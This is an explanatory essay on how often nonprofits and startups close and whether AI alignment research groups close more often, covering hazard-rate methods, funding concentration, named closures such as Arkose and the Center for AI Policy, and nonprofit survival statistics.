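# How often nonprofits and startups close, and whether AI alignment groups close more often

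## How the death of an organization is defined and measured

AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Since 2024, a few of the organizations known for it have closed, or have kept their name but switched to other work. Funders would like to know whether this is a sign of a problem in the field or just typical of small, young organizations. Sociologists and economists have counted the deaths of businesses and charities for decades, but comparisons with their counts are easy to get wrong because people define and count organizational deaths in different ways.

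An alignment group is an organization or team whose main work is alignment research. It may be a charity, a startup, a university lab or a team inside a large AI company. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, listed 69 groups in technical AI safety, a slightly wider field that also includes security and model testing. Of these, 44 started in 2022 or later, and 54 had ten or fewer full-time staff. The median was five. (The staff counts are guesses from team pages and LinkedIn. One reader, who works at a group that McAleese put at ten, counted about 18.) Most of the independent groups depend on grants. FAR.AI, one of the larger ones, raised over $30 million in commitments during 2025 and named five principal supporters in its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. The field's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy,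 at $409 million in 2025, compared with $60 million for the next largest, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

A base rate is how often something happens in a comparable population, and it is a sensible first guess about a new case. If 5 of every 100 small research charities close in a year, 5% is a fair starting guess for an alignment group we know nothing else about. The population chosen for the comparison is called the reference class. Small charities, venture-backed startups and university institutes all resemble alignment groups in some respects, and no rule determines which to use. McAleese had the same problem in finding a comparison for the size of the field. In the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese offered two extremes: the Apollo program, which involved about 400,000 people, and the law of gravitation, which involved one person,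 Newton.

Even researchers who agree on which class of organizations to count can get very different results. *Out of sight but not out of mind* (Yang and Aldrich, 2012) collects published five-year survival rates for new businesses, which range from 20% to 70%. Some of that spread is real, since industries, countries and decades differ. Yang and Aldrich attribute part of it to errors of method, which could also distort a count of alignment groups.

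### Hazard rates and survival curves

The hazard rate is the chance that an organization still open at the start of a period, usually a year, closes during that period. For example, if 100 groups start together and 10 close in the first year and 9 in the second, the hazard rate is 10% in both years, because only 90 groups were still open when the second year began.

A survival curve shows the share of the original groups still alive after each year. If the hazard is the same every year, call it *h*, then each year leaves a fraction 1 − *h* of those that entered it, and after *n* years the surviving share is

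S(n) = (1 − h)^n

| Hazard rate per year | Alive after 5 years | Alive after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 82% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% |

The difference between an annual hazard of 2% and one of 10% may be hard to notice in any single year, but over ten years a field would lose about a fifth of its groups at 2% and about two thirds at 10%. The formula also gives a rough idea of how many closures to expect. In a field of 70 groups, a hazard of 5% means three or four closures a year, even when nothing unusual is happening.

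A survival rate can also be converted into a yearly hazard. A five-year survival of 70% corresponds to a constant hazard of about 7% a year, and a survival of 20% to about 28%. The estimates that Yang and Aldrich collected therefore differ by a factor of four in yearly risk, so a funder who relies on the wrong one could badly misjudge how likely a group is to close.

Hazards are seldom constant. In most populations they fall as organizations age, and the chance of surviving n years is then the product of the survival rates for each year: S(n) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ). In a 1986 study of voluntary social service organizations, reviewed by Yang and Aldrich, Singh and colleagues estimated a hazard of 5.2% in the first year, 3.7% in the fifth and 2.7% in the tenth. An average hazard from a population of old organizations will therefore probably be too low for a field full of three-year-old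 organizations. Hazards also need to be in the same units before they are compared. Researchers who study startups often work in months, and a hazard of 2% a month is more than 21% a year.

### Counting organization-years

Groups start and stop at different times, so the percentage of groups that closed does not give a rate. Researchers usually count organization-years instead, where one organization-year is one organization observed for one year. Closures divided by organization-years give the average hazard rate. Two closures in 40 organization-years give a rate of 5% a year, whether the 40 came from 40 groups observed for one year or 8 groups observed for five.

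Yang and Aldrich explain the main pitfalls with a diagram of four startups, and it is easier to follow with dates on it. Say a study runs from the start of 2021 to the end of 2025:

- Group A opened at the start of 2016 and is still running when the study ends.
- Group B opened at the start of 2019 and closes at the end of 2023.
- Group C opens on the study's first day and closes after two years.
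- Group D opens on the same day as C and is still running at the end.

The researchers watch A for five years, B for three, C for two and D for five, a total of 15 organization-years. Two of the organizations close in that time, so the closure rate is 13% a year.

A and D are censored, meaning they were still open when the study ended, so we know only that they lasted at least that long. Dropping them would overstate the hazard, raising it to 40%, because only the two closures and five organization-years of B and C would remain.

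The opposite error can come from A and B, which the researchers first observed after both had already survived for a while. Statisticians call this left truncation. Other groups may have opened alongside A in 2016 and closed in 2018, before the researchers could learn of them. If the researchers count the seven years that A and B together existed before 2021, they add time in which they could not have observed a closure, and the hazard drops to 2 in 22, or 9%. When founding dates are known, the researchers can avoid this error by entering each organization at the age it had reached when observation began and leaving out its earlier years.

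The effect can be large, because most studies find their organizations in official registers and many new ventures close before they register. Yang and Aldrich report that only 26% of new ventures in the United States had formally registered with a government agency. To include unregistered ventures, they used a survey that screened 31,845 American adults, found 1,214 who were starting a business, and interviewed them again each year. In that sample, *“The liability of newness” revisited* (Yang and Aldrich, 2017) found a peak hazard of 2.6% a month. Brüderl and Schüssler had found a peak of 1.8% among firms already registered with Munich's chamber of commerce. The two samples come from different countries, so registration may not explain the whole gap.

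Survivorship bias is a cruder mistake, which comes from looking only at survivors. Scientific American's *The Perils of “Survivorship Bias”* gives the standard example. Steve Jobs, Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg make dropping out of college look like a way to get rich, because no one hears about the far larger number of dropouts whose companies failed. Similarly, a directory of today's alignment groups would show no closures, because it would leave out the groups that had closed.

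McAleese's list includes closed groups, so it avoids the worst of this problem. But McAleese found the groups with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, and then visited their websites. A group that broke up in 2019 after eight months and let its web address lapse would be hard to find that way. A change between versions of the list hints at this problem. A reader pointed out that McAleese's estimate of the number of researchers in 2016 rose from under 50 in the 2022 version to over 100 in the 2025 version. McAleese attributed this partly to including more organizations and partly to a simpler way of filling in past staff numbers. To the extent that the added organizations explain the increase, they are a concern for a count of closures, because a group overlooked in 2022 was more likely to be found by 2025 if it was still operating.

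### Closure, exit and change of mission

A closure means that an organization stops operating, while an exit means that it disappears from a list or register for any reason, including closure. Searing (2020), in *Life, Death, and Zombies*, cites figures from Mark Hager's study of a panel of nonprofits in Minneapolis-St Paul, where 73 organizations left the panel and 37 of those closed outright. The other reasons Hager and colleagues recorded for leaving were mergers, acquisitions, relocations and changes of tax status. Counting every exit as a death would have roughly doubled the reported death rate.

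In *Challenges in Assessing the Scope and Dynamics of the Nonprofit Sector*, Hernandez Ortiz and Hager (2023) found the same problem on a national scale. They followed 2,993 American charities that had filed a tax return in 2000. Three years later, a survey firm tried to call them all, and 310 appeared to have closed, either because they confirmed it or because they could not be reached. Yet 191 of those 310 showed signs of activity in the tax filings for 2006 to 2008. By 2020, 733 of the original charities had dropped off the federal list of tax-exempt organizations, but Hernandez Ortiz and Hager found a formal report of termination for only 38 of them. Incomplete digital records explain part of the gap. When they checked a few cases by hand, mergers were the most common explanation.

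In 2011 the US tax authority, the IRS, revoked the tax-exempt status of more than 275,000 nonprofits that had not filed for several years. Hernandez Ortiz and Hager note that these included organizations that were merely behind on their paperwork as well as defunct ones. The revocations also had nothing to do with age, so a piece published by CEP, the Center for Effective Philanthropy, is wrong to cite them as a sign of high "infant mortality".

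How a group ended also matters to a funder. Arkose, a nonprofit that encouraged experienced machine learning professionals to move into AI safety research, held calls with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025 and then announced that it was closing for lack of funding. The Future of Humanity Institute, a group at Oxford University that helped start alignment research, closed on 16 April 2024 after 19 years. By the institute's own account, the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, froze its hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Because the institute was not allowed to raise money, its closure does not show that donors were unwilling to support it.

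Other organizations finish their task, or the task goes away. Searing studied eight small mental health nonprofits in New York State. Of the four that were dead or close to it, two had focused on a particular law or regulation. When the law failed or changed, they disappeared or started again as something else.

An organization's work may continue after it merges with another or a larger body absorbs it. Hernandez Ortiz and Hager found an Oregon theater that had stopped filing and lost its tax-exempt status but was in full operation under a city's control.

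Searing calls an organization a zombie if it has never formally disbanded but no longer pursues its mission, and reincarnated if most of its people dissolve it and set up another with a similar purpose. Something like reincarnation has happened to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a funder of AI alignment work. It announced in August 2026 that it was closing, and Manifund now lists a Transformative AI Fund as "formerly LTFF".

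These endings are hard to tell apart from tax records alone. Searing first used tax records to sort the eight nonprofits into four living and four dead, then interviewed the people who had run them. Half of the labels turned out to be wrong. Of the four organizations labeled dead, only one had actually died; one was operating normally, one was a zombie and one had reincarnated. One of the four labeled living had lost its tax exemption and got it back.

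A change of mission is the hardest case to classify. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent two decades mainly on technical research, but in 2024 it announced that its new top priority was public communication and policy change, because its leaders had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time. A member of its communications team, replying to a post by Roko (2024) on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that some alignment research continued, "though much less than before". McAleese's table of technical groups lists MIRI as closed in 2024, while the table of non-technical groups lists it as founded that year, with a staff of five. A funder who wanted alignment research could reasonably record a loss, since most of that research has ended. But MIRI did not close, and including it in a closure rate would make alignment groups look more fragile than the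 businesses they are compared with, because a bakery that becomes a café is not counted as closed.

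## Three views of closures among alignment groups

People in and around AI alignment disagree about the field's closures. Some think they are ordinary, because alignment groups are young and small and such organizations often close. Others blame a funding system in which a few donors tend to make the same decisions. Still others think that too few groups close, and that money and people stay too long in weak projects. Much of the argument takes place on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), the discussion site of a movement concerned with how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of the field's founders and funders come from that movement.

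More than one of these views can be right. For example, the field's closure rate could be ordinary and still too low, or it could be ordinary because small charities everywhere have fragile funding.

### The view that closures are ordinary

Most alignment groups are young and small, and in most populations researchers have studied, such organizations close at higher rates than older and larger ones. Some alignment groups will therefore probably close every year even if managers and funders make no unusual mistakes, so a few closures are only weak evidence that something is wrong.

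To see how weak this evidence is, suppose a field of 70 groups has four closures in one year. The chance of exactly four closures is about 19% if the hazard rate is 5%, and about 9% if it is 10%. A funder who began the year thinking the two rates equally likely should end it about 69% confident in the lower one. That is a small shift, even though the two rates would leave the field in very different states after ten years. For the same reason, four closures are also poor evidence that the field is healthy. The calculation also assumes that groups close independently, which is doubtful if they share a donor.

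Some people have looked for a base rate. In December 2022, Englander asked EA Forum readers how many organizations had started in the past five years, how many still existed and how well they had done (*Do we know success rates for organizations/initiatives?*). Englander wanted to improve the success rate of grants and pointed out that no one could measure an improvement without knowing the starting rate. The only person who replied suggested posting the question in a thread about building a database of base rates.

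In *Starting a company is like chewing glass*, the pseudonymous writer Anneal put the success rate at 5% for startups that go through Y Combinator, a program that invests in new companies and trains their founders. Anneal expected AI safety labs to do worse because their founders have no settled science to build on, fewer people to hire and hardly anyone to copy. But the 5% comes from an article about unicorns, startups worth more than $1 billion. A company can stay open for decades without coming close to that value, so the figure doesn't show how often startups close. Anneal also told a commenter that the post was venting a feeling and was not really meant to make claims.

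The replies are more useful because they discuss which organizations make a fair comparison. Adam Binks thought Y Combinator companies were a fair comparison for a lab that plans to grow large and sell products, but that researchers living on grants have more in common with an academic research group. Someone who had recently founded a safety lab agreed, and added that startups struggle partly because thousands of talented people chase the same ideas, which is not true of AI safety. Another commenter preferred to compare with the charities launched by Charity Entrepreneurship, the incubation program of a nonprofit now called Ambitious Impact (AIM). These charities are funded by donors and run by people from the same movement, and the commenter said about 65% were at least moderately successful. The expected success rate could therefore be 5% or 65% depending on the comparison, although "success"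 means something very different in each case.

Failure rates also depend on how much risk investors will accept. Y Combinator could probably raise its success rate by admitting only its safest applicants, but it would then miss some of the companies whose returns cover its losses on the others. Some people want alignment funders to accept similar risks. *There should be more alignment driven startups* advises founders to expect that "most will fail", but argues that the few successes could be worth a great deal. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety lab Apollo Research, argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that little would be lost even if more than half of new groups failed. He reasoned that many of their staff would otherwise have found no way into the field or would have worked on making AI more capable, and that staff from failed groups could join other ones.

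If funders followed this advice, a high closure rate would reflect their own choices, and comparing alignment groups with more cautious funders' grantees would make the field look worse than it is.

### The view that funding is too fragile

The argument has four premises:

1. Most independent alignment groups live on grants and have a short runway, meaning that they hold only enough money to operate for some months. A group that cannot renew its grants soon closes.
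2. A few funders make most of the grants.
3. Those funders share advisers and information, so when one of them turns a group down, the others often do as well.
4. Funders sometimes misjudge a group.

These premises imply that one mistaken judgment can close a good group. The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Suppose a good group has five possible funders, each with an even chance of turning it down. If they decide independently, all five will refuse about 3% of the time. That rises to 50% if the other four copy the first.

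The clearest example of one funder copying another comes from AI Safety Support, a project that coached newcomers to the field and ran a newsletter. In *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, its leader, JJ, announced an indefinite pause and explained in the comments that the money had run out during a long wait for a decision from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). A private donor could have paid for another year but held back, mainly because the LTFF had not decided. The donor assumed that the fund had plenty of money and so must have doubts about the project. The fund was actually short of money. JJ learned this a few days after announcing the pause, and was told that the fund would already have rejected the application if it had fallen below the usual bar.

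The donor treated a delay as a bad review, so one funder's behavior determined another's. Money was not the only problem, because JJ was also burned out and no longer wanted to run the project even with full funding.

Arkose, the nonprofit that tried to bring experienced machine learning professionals into safety research, is a less clear case. In the year before it closed, it applied to every major funder in its field and several minor ones. It received little feedback, and often none. With little money left, its staff chose to close rather than redesign the program to meet objections they could only guess at. One guess was that funders feared a clumsy approach would put senior researchers off the subject.

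The closure notice also reports that 78% of the professionals who gave feedback said their first call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. Only 52% gave feedback, so those who said this were about 41% of everyone called, and they answered immediately after the call, before they could have done much. Arkose also had six-month follow-up data, but withheld individual successes for privacy reasons. The notice does not give Arkose's budget or the sum it had asked for. An outsider cannot tell from this whether several funders each found the program too weak for its price, or whether most of them followed one funder's judgment.

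The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied the US Congress for strong AI safety laws. It launched with money from private donors and a program called Lightspeed Grants, but already described itself as short of funds. In 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that traditional donors had not come through and that CAIP would have to shut down unless it raised more within 30 days. That June it stopped most of its work and laid off most of its staff, keeping a small reserve to review federal bills and support a network of volunteers.

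The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) estimated on its website that restarting would take about $150,000 a month, with at least six months' funding in hand. Six months comes to $900,000, or about 0.2% of what Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, gave in 2025 by Manifund's count. So the field had enough money to keep CAIP open, but its funders preferred to spend it elsewhere.

Tristan Williams, who had worked at CAIP, wrote a postmortem on the possible reasons for its closure, some of which were CAIP's own fault. It had hired too quickly, which left people in roles that did not suit them and the team without enough technical expertise. Staff also disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two members of the founding team left early. But Williams thought funders had also held advocacy to too high a standard, partly because they feared that a clumsy campaign would make AI safety a partisan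 issue. Williams estimated that advocacy received under 3% of AI safety funding and that major funders employed four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts.

Before publishing, Williams showed a draft to people who knew the funders. Several said the trouble came mainly from CAIP's own shortcomings, so Williams gave those more weight. Other advocacy groups had raised money. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, a giving guide influenced by the postmortem, repeats the postmortem's observation that Americans for Responsible Innovation had received large grants from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, was evidently willing to pay for some advocacy. However, Williams recalled eager six-figure donations in 2024 and then widespread rejection in 2025. One would expect such a swing if donors watch each other, but also if they all noticed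 the same two departures. Williams had little to do with CAIP's fundraising and could not say which explanation was right.

AI Safety Support and Arkose helped people enter the field, and CAIP lobbied, but none of the three did alignment research. If Williams is right that funders favor research over advocacy, research groups may find money more easily than CAIP did, and CAIP's closure would be a poor predictor of whether they will close.

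The number of funders has also grown. *Closing the LTFF*, the fund's 2026 announcement that it was shutting down, reports that few others made AI safety grants when the fund began in 2017 and that several now run large programs. But more funders do not always mean more independent opinions. Some of the LTFF's remaining money will go through Lightcone Commons, a joint funding round that expects to give out $15 million to $25 million the first time. Evaluators rank the projects, and each funder chooses which evaluators to follow and how closely. A group that one evaluator dislikes has other chances if funders follow different evaluators, but it could still be rejected everywhere if most follow the same ones.

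Donors may share a source of wealth as well. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports an estimate by Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI fortunes could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. (Anthropic went public that November, the Associated Press reported.) Only part of this would go to AI safety. Stan worries that outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how highly investors value those companies. A fall in their share prices could hurt many donors at once, much as the 2022 collapse of the crypto exchange FTX hurt groups that had counted on its founders' money.

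### The view that too few groups close

A business that makes nothing people want will eventually run out of customers, but a charity can continue for as long as donors fund it, and the people it serves have little say in that. Its founders seldom want to close it, and donors may find it awkward to stop giving. Skilled people and money are scarce, and some groups do far more good with them than others. If funders can tell which groups are weakest, closing those groups and moving their resources to the strongest would do more good than keeping them all open.

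The economist Arnold Kling made a version of this argument on the blog EconLog in 2008, responding to a finding that new American nonprofits very seldom close. Kling thought the sector would work better if more of them closed, because closures would show that "donors are paying attention and moving funds to nonprofits that work well". A reader added that charities often survive by changing their purpose. The March of Dimes, for example, began as a polio charity and moved on to other diseases once polio was largely beaten.

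Kling's inference is incomplete, because fickle donors, or a few donors who copied each other, would also produce many closures, just as attentive donors would. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing whether the groups that closed were worse than the ones that survived.

The debate on the EA Forum began with the opposite worry. *Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations*, an anonymous post, suggests that the movement may have become too fond of quitting. Its example was the Center for Effective Aid Policy, whose closure announcement had earned 538 karma, the forum's measure of approval. To the writer, the center seemed to be building relationships and expertise in a field where results take years. A project with a 20% chance of a huge success can be well worth funding, but it will probably look like a failure early on. A community that applauds quitting may therefore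 abandon some of its most valuable projects.

Joey Savoie of AIM disagreed. Savoie thought people kept weak projects going too long, even among AIM's own charities, which included the one in the example. In Savoie's view, the decision should depend on whether the next dollar and the next hour of a talented person's time would do more good elsewhere. If six charities started together, Savoie would expect far more good to come from closing the bottom two after two years and moving their staff and money to the top two. That would mean closing about 33%, which Savoie put at roughly double AIM's rate and far above the norm for charities.

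Whether closing a weak charity is worthwhile depends on how much of its money and working time reaches stronger ones. If an extra dollar does three times as much good at the stronger charity, more than a third of the weak charity's resources must move there. If the stronger charity is only slightly better, nearly all of them must.

Most of the replies can be read as doubts about that share. One commenter pointed out that if a charity closed, any money it had from outside the movement, such as a government grant, would not pass to AIM's best charities. Savoie answered that the AIM charities that attract outside money tend to be the ones that did well early. The commenter also thought that some people are so attached to their first project that they might not work as well on another.

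Savoie guessed that about 75% of founders who closed a charity went on to something most people would regard as very high impact. The anonymous writer replied that jobs at the best organizations attract excellent applicants anyway. A founder who takes one may displace someone nearly as good, so moving people may gain much less than moving money. The writer concluded that founders and funders could reasonably disagree, because a funder can put the money into a better charity the next day, while a founder who still believes in the idea may do better to change course and look for other donors.

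Savoie's proposal also depends on someone picking the bottom two correctly. If a ranking after two years were no better than chance, AIM would close the eventual best of six charities a third of the time.

AIM has published its shutdown rate several times. In February 2022 Sarek (2022), in *CE is scaling*, reported that about a fifth of its charities closed in their first 24 months without significant impact. It had launched 18 by then. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026) quoted Samantha Kagel, AIM's new chief executive, who put the rate at about 25% in the first two years. Converting these to yearly hazards makes them easier to compare with other populations:

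| Figure | Closed within two years | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| AIM's rate implied by Savoie's "about double" | about 17% | 9% |
| AIM's rate in 2022 | about 20% | 11% |
| AIM's rate in 2026 | about 25% | 13% |
| Savoie's proposal | about 33% | 18% |

The differences between AIM's three figures may well be due to chance. If four of the first 18 charities closed, the underlying two-year rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 45%. Charity Entrepreneurship's *After launch how are CE charities progressing* gives a fourth figure, 20%, which is harder to use because it covers charities that had closed "or might in the future", with no time limit. One reader found the post's success rates "implausibly good" and wanted an outside evaluation.

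Kagel would not mind a higher number. A program that bets on a few big successes should expect many failures, and Kagel thinks "the real failures are when orgs have middling impact for too long". Some of AIM's charities close because the idea was wrong. The Maternal Health Initiative, for example, collected its own data and found that the research behind its program had tracked the wrong outcomes. Others close because the founders fall out or work badly together.

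AIM's closure rate is an imperfect base rate for alignment groups, although its charities are also young, small and donor-funded. AIM encourages charities to close when they miss their targets, so its rate partly reflects that policy. AIM also chooses the ideas, trains the founders and helps them raise their first year's money, which most alignment groups have to manage alone.

Savoie's rule would be harder to apply to alignment research. AIM can compare its health charities by the years of healthy life they save per dollar. Alignment has no agreed measure like this, and experts disagree about which lines of research are promising. A funder who tried to close the bottom third of alignment groups might identify them little better than chance.

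The LTFF closed voluntarily, in a way Savoie might approve of. Its managers still had money to give, but decided they had better uses for their time. They arranged to distribute up to three quarters of the remaining balance themselves, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and to give the rest to the Transformative AI Fund. But a research team's shared knowledge is probably harder to hand over than money.

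### Where the views part

The disagreements come down to four questions.

If closures among alignment groups are ordinary, these groups should close about as often as comparable organizations of similar age and size. A much higher rate would suggest a cause peculiar to the field, and funding would be an obvious possibility. A much lower rate would give some support to Savoie and Kagel, although a closure rate alone cannot prove that the right groups are closing.

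The right response also depends on why young groups are more likely to close. They may close because their founders are still learning how to run an organization, in which case good advice would help. They may close because their first grant runs out before they have results to show, in which case longer grants would help. Or they may close because founders and donors have learned that the idea was bad, in which case more funding would only delay a closure that should happen.

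The effect of donor concentration is also uncertain. A group with one donor can lose all its funding in a single decision, but one large, patient donor may be steadier than ten small ones who all follow the same advice. AI Safety Support is an example of donors copying other donors, but it isn't enough to establish how often this happens or whether groups with more donors survive longer.

People disagree most about how much harm a closure does. Savoie thinks it does little because staff and money move on to better projects. Green-Lowe warned that closing CAIP would damage its relationships in Congress and make it harder for later advocates to be heard. Hobbhahn expected failed groups to do little harm, but also believed the field had too few places for the people who wanted to work in it. If that is still true, the staff of a closed group may struggle to find another alignment job, and some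 will probably leave the field.

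## How often nonprofits and startups close

Businesses close much more often than nonprofits. About half of new American businesses are gone within five years, while only 1% to 2% of all American nonprofits close each year. However, the two figures cover organizations of very different ages, and the nonprofit figure is based on poor records.

### New businesses

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracked the private businesses that were new in March 2013. After one year 79.6% were still operating, after five years 50.6%, and after ten years 34.7%. The annual closure rate, meaning the share of businesses open at the start of a year that closed during it, fell from 20% in the first year to 13% in the second and 11% in the third. From the sixth year on, it stayed between about 6% and 8%. It averaged 12.7% over the first five years and 7.3% over the next five.

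A newer cohort survived at about the same rate, despite the pandemic. Axios (2025) reported that 51.6% of businesses that opened in the year to March 2019 were still open in March 2024. Five-year survival was 57.6% in West Virginia but 41.1% in Washington State, equivalent to average closure rates of about 10% and 16% a year.

The risk of closing continues to fall as businesses age, but it stays well above zero. According to Sherwood News (2025), about a third of businesses founded since 1994 lasted ten years, a fifth lasted twenty and 13% lasted thirty. That works out to about 5% of surviving businesses closing each year in their second decade, and about 4% in their third.

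Most research and software companies fall under two of the bureau's industry headings, "professional, scientific, and technical services" and "information". Their five-year survival rates were slightly below average, at 46.3% and 44.3%, or closure rates of about 14% and 15% a year.

These headings are only a stand-in for venture-backed startups, which are probably the businesses most like an AI safety company. A consultancy without clients usually has to close quickly, while a venture-backed startup can spend its investors' money for a year or two before it has any customers, and then close suddenly when it fails to raise more. Its risk of closing may therefore peak later than the bureau's figures suggest. Investors also choose which companies to back, so the survival rate of venture-backed startups could be higher or lower than the average for new businesses.

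The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts establishments instead of firms. An establishment is usually a single place of business (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2010), so a chain that shuts one of its shops adds a closure even though the company survives. By 2023, the bureau counted about 1.6 million more private employers' establishments than the Census Bureau did. *New U.S. Business Establishments* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, identifies two main causes of the gap. Some firms have many more establishments in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' records than in the Census Bureau's, and the Census Bureau leaves out a large group of employers who care for elderly and disabled people.

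### Nonprofits

Harrison and Oxley (2025) give the best recent estimate for nonprofits in *Nonprofit Entry, Exit, and Implications for Sector Growth*. They used the longest panel of American nonprofits they knew of. Each year, new organizations added 4% to 5% to the total and exits removed 1% to 2%, so the sector grew every year regardless of the economy. At 3% a year, it would double in about 23 years.

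Harrison and Oxley argue that people pay too much attention to how many nonprofits start and too little to how few close. A quick calculation supports them. If nonprofits closed at 7% a year, as businesses aged five to ten do, the sector would shrink by 2% or 3% a year at the same founding rate.

Harrison and Laincz found a similar figure in an earlier study of tax returns, *Entry and Exit in the Nonprofit Sector*. The study covered American public charities from 1989 to 2003, and the average exit rate for 1989 to 2000 was 2.14% a year. Like new firms, new charities started small and then grew faster than established organizations. The main difference was that new charities disappeared much less often than new firms.

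Age does not fully explain why businesses close more often than nonprofits. The median organization on the US tax authority's list of nonprofits was 20 years old in 2014 (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2014), so the sector's average closure rate mostly reflects mature organizations. But businesses of about that age close at 4% or 5% a year, more than twice the nonprofit rate.

Some counts fall below 1% a year or above 2%. Lu, Shon and Zhang (2019), in *How Do Nonprofits Fail?*, followed 272,729 American charities between 2005 and 2015 and found that 9,663 dissolved, or 0.7% a year over 1,407,017 organization-years. Henson (2014), in *The Survival of Nonprofits in the United States*, found 1,857 failures among 110,758 organizations for 1998 to 2003, or about 0.3% a year. Lecy and Van Holm (2015), in *The End is Nigh*, report an average death rate of 5% a year across 313 metropolitan areas, with individual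 areas ranging from 2% to 11%.

Much of this spread probably comes from how each study defined closure. Lu and colleagues counted a charity as dissolved only if it missed three annual returns in a row, automatically lost its tax exemption and never got it back. That definition leaves out charities that filed a final return and closed, so 0.7% is probably too low. Lecy and Van Holm used a database of charities that file full tax returns. A charity that becomes too small to file one can drop out of that database while still operating, so 5% is probably too high.

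The Minneapolis-St Paul panel is small, but it avoids this problem because Hager and colleagues found out why organizations had left. The panel began with 229 charities and ran for 14 years. Of the 73 that left, 37 had closed outright. If all 229 had stayed, the panel would have covered 3,206 organization-years. If the departures came at a steady pace, each organization that left missed about seven years on average, which reduces the total to about 2,700. The hazard is then 1.4% a year for closures and 2.7% for all departures.

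The result is close to Harrison and Oxley's range, even though the method was very different. The panel included only charities that already existed when the study began, so the result is weak evidence about the risk of closing in a charity's first years.

### Why nonprofits close less often

Harrison and Laincz explain the low exit rate with a 1982 model by the economist Boyan Jovanovic. In that model, founders do not know at the start how good their business will be. They learn more from each year's results and close the business once enough bad results convince them that it is worth more closed than open.

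Harrison and Laincz made two changes to fit this to charities. The people who run a charity care about something other than profit, and the law forbids them from dividing its money among themselves. Both raise the "exit threshold," meaning that results have to get worse before the organization closes.

A simplified version shows how. Let V be what the people in charge expect to earn if the organization stays open, W what they could earn elsewhere, and K what the organization's property would fetch if they sold it. The owners of a business will stay open as long as

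V ≥ W + K

because they can keep K if they close. The people who run a charity cannot keep K. They do get something from pursuing the mission, and if M is what that is worth to them, they will stay open as long as

V + M ≥ W

Suppose W and K are both $100,000 and M is $50,000. The business's owners will close it once V drops below $200,000, while the charity will continue until V drops below $50,000. In general, the charity's threshold for closing is lower by K + M.

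The model covers when people want to close an organization, but some have no choice. A charity that cannot pay its staff has to stop paid work, however much they believe in it. This matters less for a typical charity because so many are tiny. Organizations that had under $25,000 in assets, or were too small to have to report any, made up 80% of the openings and 89% of the closures that Nonprofit Quarterly counted between 2005 and 2014. A gardening club run by volunteers can survive a year without income, but a research group with five salaries to pay usually can't. The national rate could therefore underestimate how often such research groups close, even if their founders are just as stubborn.

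A strong belief in the mission can also make people more willing to close their organization. M is large when people think their own organization is the best way to pursue the mission. If they come to think they could do more for it elsewhere, the mission counts toward W instead, which gives them a reason to leave. The incubator AIM encourages its founders to think this way, and its charities close far more often than nonprofits in general.

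The model also gives some support to Arnold Kling's view that too few nonprofits close, because a high exit threshold keeps weak charities open as well as good ones.

### The claim that half of nonprofits fail

Advice for people starting a charity often includes a much higher failure rate. Ebarb (2019) wrote in *Nonprofits Fail* that about 30% of nonprofits no longer exist after ten years, citing the National Center for Charitable Statistics (NCCS), and that over half are "destined to fail or stall within a few years", citing Forbes. Miller repeats both claims in nearly the same words in *Boards*, a trade press article.

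The 30% figure probably comes from a fact-check during the 2016 presidential race. In October 2015, the candidate Ben Carson said on television that nine out of ten nonprofits fail. *Ben Carson on Nonprofit Failures* (FactCheck.org, 2015) reports that Thomas Pollak of NCCS said the data did not support Carson. Pollak's figures showed that 64% of the nonprofits that gained tax-exempt status in 2005 were still active in 2015, and 36% were not. Ebarb presents the 30% as a correction to Carson's claim, and it looks like a loose version of Pollak's figures.

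The 36% is an exit rate, which includes mergers and other changes as well as closures. In Minneapolis-St Paul, about half the exits were closures. If the same was true of the 2005 nonprofits, about 18% of them had closed within ten years, compared with 65% of the businesses that started in 2013. Pollak also sent figures for 1994, which show that 51.3% of the nonprofits from that year were still active 21 years later.

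The claim that half fail has a weaker basis. Ebarb and Miller credit Forbes but name no article, and "fail or stall" would include a charity that stays open without growing. *Common Reasons Why New Nonprofits Fail And How To Avoid It*, a page by the fundraising software company Bloomerang, gives a version of the claim in which half will "hit the wall" in their first twelve months. By comparison, about 20% of new businesses close in their first year.

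The claim may also come from business statistics. An article in NonProfit PRO says that failure rates for nonprofits are hard to determine and suggests using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for businesses as a guide, including the 50% that fail within five years. A reader could easily mistake that figure for a measured failure rate for nonprofits.

Failure rates depend heavily on how survival is defined. Of the public charities that gained their status in 2005, nearly one in four filed a tax return with financial details in 2015. Many of the others were missing because they were small, since a charity with $50,000 or less in annual income can instead file a short online notice, the e-Postcard (Form 990-N). Counting only the charities that filed detailed returns as survivors would therefore overstate the failure rate, putting it at about three quarters within ten years.

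### Errors in the tax registers

Most of the American figures above come from the IRS, the US tax authority, which keeps a master list of tax-exempt organizations and collects their annual returns. Both sources can make an active charity look closed or a closed one look active.

Hernandez Ortiz and Hager compared the master list from year to year and found that about 23,000 organizations (2.1% of the list) dropped off in 1996 and about 46,000 (2.6%) in 2020. In their sample of 2,993 charities, 733 left the list over 20 years, an exit rate of 1.4% a year.

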